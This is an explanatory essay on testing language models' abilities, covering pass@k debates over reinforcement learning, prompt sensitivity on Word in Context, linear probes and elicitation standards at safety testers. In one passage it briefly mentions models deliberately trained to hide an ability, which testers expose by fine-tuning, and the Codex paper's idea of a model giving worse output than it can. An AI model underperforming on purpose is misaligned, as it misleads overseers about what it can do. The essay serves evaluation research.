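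In a larger experiment, the researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and these labels replaced human preferences in training. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Human labels may therefore add more on tasks with a definite right answer that the base model often misses.

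### One attempt or a hundred

Since 2024, much of the argument has been about reasoning models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes many solutions, and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more likely. To find out whether the base model could already solve the same problems, researchers let it try each of them many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

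pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time on one attempt has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100.

In "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the models better at picking solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did widen that range. Wen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that post-training adds little.

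Training can raise a model's average score for one attempt but lower it for a hundred, because it can affect the problems in a test differently. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves half the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average score for one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while its average for 100 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

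A model can also score well on pass@k by luck. Someone who guesses among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Guessing is less likely to work on open questions, but it still can. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems, so luck can't explain the whole result.

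"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" (2025) objects mainly that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. It therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. On this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems, even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge recognises bad reasoning.

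Another reply is that the earlier models hadn't trained for long enough. "ProRL" (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks produced a model that solved some problems its base model failed to solve however many attempts it had. This is the best evidence of the three that such training can add an ability, but it can't show that the base model had zero chance of solving those problems. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt fails 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never succeed in any practical test. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to 50%, "made accessible" is a strange description of the change, even if the formula for ideal training allows it.

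In "Reasoning with Sampling" (2025), Karan and Du improved the way text is drawn from the base model, without any further training. Their method favours whole solutions that are probable under the model, whereas lowering the temperature favours probable next steps. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which has a probability of 60%, or step B, which has 40%. After A, there are ten equally likely ways to continue, and after B there is only one. Each complete solution through A then has a probability of 6%, and the one through B has 40%. Lowering the temperature would therefore make A more likely, because A is the more probable first step, while their method would favour the solution through B.

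A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the next step and rescales them, so A gets 69%. Karan and Du's method instead squares the probabilities of complete solutions. The ten that start with A then total 0.036 and the one that starts with B has 0.16, so B gets 82% after rescaling. Their method therefore favours a step that leads to a highly probable complete solution, whereas low temperature favours a step that is probable in itself. Listing every possible solution is infeasible, so they approximated the result by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and using the model's probabilities to decide which version to keep.

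On maths, coding and science problems, single answers from base models sampled this way were nearly as good as those from the same models after reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method doesn't check any answers, so it avoids the problem of lucky guesses, but the model has to write several times as much text for each answer. The results suggest that, for these models and problems, much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from choosing better among solutions the base model already favoured. This doesn't contradict "ProRL", which concerns problems that the base model almost never solves.

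### Base models that have read instructions

All of these comparisons assume that the base model has had no instruction tuning. That assumption is fair for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less so for newer base models with instruction-like text in their pretraining data. Some developers add such text, and the web now contains many conversations with chatbots. A model trained on such text may answer a bare question because its training data contains many examples of a question followed by a good answer.

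In "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the base models of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on maths problems in several formats. Researchers often wrap each problem in a *template*, fixed text that marks it as a user's request and introduces the assistant's reply. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template. They answered every bare question, and the maths versions' average score was about 60% higher than with a standard prompt of four solved examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the developers had pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers.

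Such a model performs best when given a bare question, and adding a template makes it perform worse, the opposite of what early users of GPT-3 found. This also changes what counts as a gain from reinforcement learning. If researchers measure the base model with an unsuitable template and then train it with the same one, the first part of the improvement may only undo the template's damage. The training then appears to teach reasoning that the model would have shown without the template.

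Experiments on a single family of models are therefore a weak basis for general claims. Wen and colleagues note that several other studies of training without labels used particular Qwen models and tested only maths or code. They used Llama and Claude models themselves, and included less clear-cut tasks such as judging helpfulness. They could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, so it may have contained some of the test questions. They say that Claude's pretraining data certainly did not contain the material for the Claude assistant.

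## What a test of a base model does and does not show

If a base model answers a set of questions correctly, it can answer them, but wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the prompt, the layout or the sampling settings may have caused them. One early user of GPT-3 wrote that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sabeti wrote in *GPT-3* that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The same is true of tests of people. A child can do badly on an intelligence test because of boredom, fear of the tester or poor English, but can hardly do well by accident.

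### What counts as an ability

So far, a model's ability has loosely meant what it could do under some suitable set-up. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the Codex paper, gives a more exact definition, calling a model *capable* of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that somebody can get the model to perform the task by prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, "model surgery", or another technique that draws on what is latent in the model without adding anything new. The second is that the model is capable of another task that it could not solve without performing the first.

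The second condition allows indirect tests. Suppose a model translates "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors" into French and picks a suitable verb each time. If it could only do that by telling the two meanings of "admit" apart, then it can tell them apart, even if it fails when asked directly whether the word means the same thing in both sentences. But it is hard to rule out other explanations, because the model might have memorised translations of both phrases from its training data.

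Meeting either condition is enough to show that a model has an ability, but the paper doesn't claim that either is necessary, so a model that has met neither so far might still have the ability. The first condition is also partly circular, because it depends on the difference between bringing out an ability and adding one, which is often what is in dispute. Neither condition specifies how often the model has to succeed.

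The paper's account of misalignment depends on this definition. It counts a model as misaligned with the user's intent if the model gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. A tester who underestimates the model's ability will therefore mistake misalignment for incompetence. For example, Codex writes worse code after buggy examples, and a tester who had never given it a prompt without bugs would take this for a lack of ability.

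A correct answer is evidence of an ability only if nothing else explains it. Other possible explanations include a lucky guess, a prompt tuned on the test's own answers, or a copy of the test in the training data. Luck becomes a bigger problem when testers try many prompts. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a tester tries 30 prompts on a model that only guesses, and the guesses are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one prompt reaches 15. A tester who reports only that prompt will wrongly credit the model with knowledge. Testing the same prompt on new questions would soon expose the mistake.

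### Word in Context

The best-known failure in the GPT-3 paper was on *Word in Context*, a test that gives two sentences containing the same word and asks whether it has the same meaning in both. The "admit" sentences above are one of its items, and the answer is no. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-3 scored 49.4% with solved examples. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without much success. Other users later claimed that a better prompt took GPT-3 above 70%.

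The run behind that claim dates from August 2020 and used the original base model at a temperature of zero. It split the task into three prompts. In the first, Tom said one of the sentences and, when asked what the word meant there, clarified that it was another word for something, which GPT-3 had to fill in. The second prompt repeated that sentence with GPT-3's answer and then asked about the other sentence in the same way, which made GPT-3 likely to reuse its answer if the meaning was the same. The last prompt attributed one meaning to Tom and the other to Jerry, and asked whether they were "basically saying the same thing". Each prompt began with examples made from the training set, with synonyms that GPT-3 itself had supplied. Some of these synonyms were poor, such as "cheat or swindle" for "play" in the sense of playing the casinos.

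GPT-3 got 442 of 638 pairs right this way (69.3%). It passed 70% only on nouns (71.6%), so the claim slightly overstates the overall result. The main point still holds, because guessing would score about 50%, with a standard error of about two points, and luck is very unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. Comments in the code give 67.24% for what was probably an earlier run on the same pairs, so adjusting the method to the test may have added a point or two.

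In *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do* (2023), Brockman returned to the question with simpler prompts. These gave the model both sentences together and had it write down what the word meant in each before answering. He tried this as plain text, as JSON (a format for structured data) and as imaginary computer code, each with ten solved examples, and also tried the code version with no examples. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) contains the code and results, and adds some later models, including GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

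| Model | Plain text | JSON | Code | Code, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 60 | 57 | 55 | 47 |
| text-davinci-001 | 61 | 58 | 52 | 52 |
| text-davinci-002 | 39 | 63 | 65 | 55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 73 |

The original GPT-3 is the only base model here, and its best score is nine points below that of the 2020 run, possibly because the 2020 run used a separate prompt for the verdict, which gave the two meanings without the sentences they came from. Someone who had tried only the method in the last column would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task, and someone who had tried only Brockman's prompts would have concluded that it was weak at it.

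The rise in the later rows is harder to interpret because the newer models all had post-training, and Brockman warns that the test pairs may have been in their training data.

GPT-3's parameters didn't change, so up to a point it could do the task all along. But the person who designed the 2020 prompts, not GPT-3, came up with the plan of comparing two meanings by first finding a synonym for each. The run shows that GPT-3 can find the synonyms and compare them when someone else has put those steps together.

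### Questions from a game

In 2020, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tried out many common-sense questions through the game AI Dungeon, looking for ones that GPT-3 would get wrong. The game was a poor stand-in for GPT-3 because its makers had trained the model further, disabled some tokens, and used only about the last 1,000 tokens of a session. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access to GPT-3 itself, then gave it the questions it had answered wrongly in the game, and it solved about half of them.

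The game may well have degraded the model, but this result, which people have taken as proof, would look much the same if it hadn't. Suppose the game's model and GPT-3 were identical, and each had a 50% chance of answering any of the questions correctly, depending on which tokens came up. The game's model would fail a random half or so of the questions, and GPT-3 would then answer about half of those correctly. Separating the two explanations would require running each question several times on both systems.

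Either way, a single failure in the game was little evidence that GPT-3 couldn't answer the question. Because Marcus and Davis had kept only the questions that went wrong, the half that GPT-3 solved isn't an estimate of its common sense in general, and the half that it missed doesn't show how often it fails. But the questions it failed in both settings are a better starting point for a claim of inability than a failure in one.

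Reynolds and McDonell likewise concluded from their translation test that the GPT-3 paper had "significantly underestimated" what the model could do without examples. Some other reported failures have held up better, including one on counting discussed below.

### Whether anything could refute a hidden ability

If every failure can be blamed on the prompt, no test could refute the claim that a model would succeed with a better prompt, and someone could say that any model can do anything.

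If any prompt is allowed, the claim that some prompt works is not only impossible to refute but true of nearly every model and task, so it gives no information about either. For almost any question, even a weak model will give the right answer if the prompt contains that answer and invites the model to copy it. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability therefore has to specify which prompts count and how much effort went into finding them.

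Setting a fixed limit on the search for prompts makes a negative result testable. Instead of "GPT-3 can't do the task", a tester can report something like "three people who knew the model well spent a week each on prompts, with 200 labelled examples to work from, and the best prompt scored 52% on new questions". Another team can repeat that search and prove the claim wrong. The limit should suit the purpose of the test. A company choosing a model for its help desk needs to know what a competent employee can get out of it in a few days, while a safety tester has to allow for somebody who will keep trying for months.

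The arithmetic of a failed search is simple. If a share q of some population of prompts would work, the chance that n prompts drawn at random from that population all fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If thirty prompts in a row fail, we can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such prompts work. After 300 failures, the figure is about 1%. But this applies only to prompts like the ones tested. A hundred failed polite requests to translate a French sentence don't show whether the model would translate it if the prompt put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it.

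*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. Shigemura asked three post-trained models, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for stories and practical advice about problems such as a missed deadline or a quarrel. None of the 300 outputs contained a solution with no proper cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. By the usual statistics, the true rate for such requests is at most about 1.2%. When asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

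The study is weak in several ways. Shigemura did all the labelling himself, counted doubtful cases as having a cause, and ran the second set of trials as an afterthought. Listing examples of miracles is also easier than building a story around one. Still, the 300 outputs do not support the conclusion that these models had learned nothing about divine intervention, though a tester who knew less about the subject might have drawn that kind of conclusion.

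Failure by several different methods is better evidence than repeated failure by one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks it as likely as not that a model has some ability. If the model has it, prompting would miss it 40% of the time, scoring by probabilities 30% of the time and light fine-tuning 20% of the time. When prompting alone fails, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 29%. When all three fail, it falls to about 2%, because

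0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.023

This treats the methods as independent, and often they aren't. If the model can't get at the letters because it receives words as tokens, all three methods may fail for that reason, and the second and third failures add very little evidence. For each failure to add more, the methods have to differ in what could go wrong with them.

Light fine-tuning has the opposite imbalance. When it succeeds, the training may have taught the model the task, as with summaries and reasoning. When it fails, the model is much less likely to have misunderstood what the tester wanted, because the training gave it many examples. Researchers have generally found fine-tuning more dependable than prompting alone for models deliberately trained to hide an ability. Fine-tuning can still fail for reasons such as a bad learning rate or too few examples, so a careful tester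 first checks that the same procedure works on a task the model is known to be able to do.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers provide a fourth kind of evidence. The early user who stated the rule about presence and absence also tested GPT-3 on *parity*, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer was a single digit, 0 or 1. GPT-3 assigned each digit a probability of almost exactly 50%, however many solved examples the prompt contained.

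This is stronger evidence than a score of 50%, which could have several causes. If GPT-3 had only favoured one digit, as it favoured one answer in Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, correcting for that bias might have recovered good answers from the same probabilities. If it had partly grasped the task, the probability of the right digit would probably have risen slightly above 50%, and further with more examples. Neither pattern appeared, so correcting the probabilities would not have recovered good answers.

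Even this doesn't show that GPT-3 can't do parity. It had to answer immediately, after a fixed amount of computation, and parity is much easier with a running tally of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1011, the tally goes odd, odd, even, odd. A base model that wrote this out would need only the last word and the next digit at each step. The result is evidence that GPT-3 can't judge parity immediately after reading examples, and it is hard to see how better wording would help with that. GPT-3's failure to reverse words is weaker evidence of inability, because spaces between the letters might have helped.

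### Information that can be read from the network

Testers can also examine the model's hidden states instead of its answers. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If the probe can separate true statements from false ones, for example, the hidden states contain information about truth, but it is much less clear that the model can use that information.

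Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, compared the two kinds of access on the same task. They used audiobook sentences in which a program had graded each word on three levels by how strongly the reader stressed it. The stress is partly predictable from the text, since readers tend to stress "bridge" more than "the". Giving each word the level it most often has in the training data gets 62.0% right.

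The model tested was Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which is not labelled as a base model. When asked for the levels with no examples, it got 58.6% right. With 500 example sentences in the prompt, it got 62.0%, the same as the simple rule. A linear probe on its hidden states got 66.7%.

The probe learns from labels, so part of its score comes from that training. To measure that part, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained the same probe on the model's embeddings, which represent each word before the network takes the surrounding words into account. The probe scored 62.9%. The remaining 3.8 points must come from the network's processing of context. A more powerful classifier would have made the comparison harder to interpret, because one reached 66.6% on random numbers assigned to each word, without any language model.

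They then checked whether a better question would close the gap between the probe and the answers. Correcting the model's probabilities, much as in calibration, raised its score only from 62.0% to 62.3%. It didn't help to ask which words a reader would say longest and loudest, instead of which were prominent, or to ask about the words two at a time. The answers did reflect some context, since they distinguished to some extent between stressed and unstressed uses of the same word, but less well than the probe did.

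They favour the explanation that the model's output reflects a different idea of emphasis from the labels. The output gives a plausible way of reading the sentence, while the labels record how one person read it. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the words, which suggests a limit to how well anyone could predict the labels from the text alone. If so, the gap is partly a misunderstanding of the task, as in many prompting failures, but 500 examples did not clear it up.

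The paper says that "represented" means only that a classifier can recover the information, and that the model may be unable to use it when it writes. Whether such information counts as an ability under the Codex paper's definition is open to argument. The probe produces the answer, and the network may have no way to use the numbers the probe reads in its own output, even though the probe seems to draw on something latent in the model.

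Changing a hidden state is a better test of whether the model uses the information in it than reading the state is. When Todd and colleagues added a function vector to GPT-J, the model began to produce antonyms, so the rest of the network could act on that information. If researchers can read something from a hidden state but changing it doesn't affect what the model writes, it is safer to say that the model contains the information but has not been shown to use it.

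### Questions the model never attempted

A low score can also fail to show how many questions the model tried to answer. The model in the earlier example attempted 60 of 100 questions and got 45 right, so it scored 45% overall and 75% on those it attempted. Its true ability could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 40 questions it would have got right.

Reporting the number of questions attempted along with both scores makes it easier to see what a new prompt has changed. Suppose another prompt gets the model to attempt 96 questions, and it answers 72 correctly. The overall score rises by 27 points, but the model is still right on 75% of its attempts, so the prompt has probably made the task clearer without making the answers better. If the model had attempted 60 questions again and got 57 right, the prompt would have improved the answers.

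A tester has to decide what counts as an attempt before seeing which answers are right. Otherwise the tester can easily excuse a silly answer as a misunderstanding and leave it out. Sabeti left out 4 of his 24 outputs because they weren't stories, which is reasonable for judging how good the stories are. But he doesn't say which of his four opening lines produced those 4 outputs, and a line that often fails to produce a story is a worse prompt than the stories it does produce suggest.

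Unattempted questions may explain the strangest number in Brockman's results, the 39% that text-davinci-002 scored with the plain-text prompt. Guessing should give about 50%, and over 638 pairs, 39% is far too low to be bad luck. If 22% of the outputs were unusable and the model guessed on the rest, its expected score would be 39%. The model might instead have understood the question and got the answer backwards. OthersideAI calls the result "a bit weird" and leaves it for later study. Counting the unusable outputs would show which explanation is right.

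Very easy questions can help when it is unclear what counts as an attempt at a task. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model*, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues reasoned that a model that fails the easiest version of a task has probably misinterpreted the request, while one that does well on easy versions and worse on hard ones is reaching the limit of its ability. They had 36 volunteers write prompts for four tasks at three levels of difficulty and gave all 432 prompts to a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

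One task was to work out prices after a discount. Moreno Casares and colleagues rated each answer from 0 (fully correct) to 1 (useless). Even the easiest discount averaged 0.71, which they take as a sign of misunderstanding. The ratings got worse as the sums got harder, which they take as a sign of limited ability. They acknowledge that a model with no ability would also fail the easiest questions, but GPT-3 had handled small sums well in other tests, so misunderstanding is the more likely cause here. The other three tasks were to write an email to a client, suggest a recipe and write a children's song. Ratings on these showed no clear trend with difficulty, and the method could not separate the two causes.

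The volunteers were ordinary people, and many had never used a language model. About a third of the email prompts left out information the model needed. For every task except the song, writing a prompt and checking the result took people longer than doing the job themselves. These results are useful for judging GPT-3 as a product in 2021, but they don't measure what it could do for an expert.

### Standards for testers

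Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have to act on negative results, so they have tried to make false negatives less likely. METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI agents can do, has its testers read through failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command that a little more work would fix. Under the British AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, testers treat the search for better prompts and tools as an experiment in its own right. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use.

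Before concluding that a base model lacks an ability, it is sensible to rule out at least the common alternative explanations for its failure. The text may not have fitted into the context window. The prompt may have suggested the wrong kind of document, or the tokens may have hidden letters or digits that the task depends on. Random sampling may also have produced a wrong answer even though the model gave the right one a high probability. This last explanation is the easiest to check, since the tester can read the probabilities directly.

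Post-training has removed much of the guesswork about what the user wants, but the set-up still affects the score. For example, a better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software repairs. In an invented example, a post-trained model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with the standard scaffold that testers use for every company's models, and 95% with a scaffold that its developer designed.

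With suitable software around it, the model can solve 95% of the puzzles, though some of the credit belongs to the software. Someone who saw only the 60% result might conclude that the model couldn't solve the rest. The 60% figure is fairer for comparing the model with others, since it doesn't depend on any developer's special features. To judge what a capable user might do with the model, the 95% figure is more relevant.
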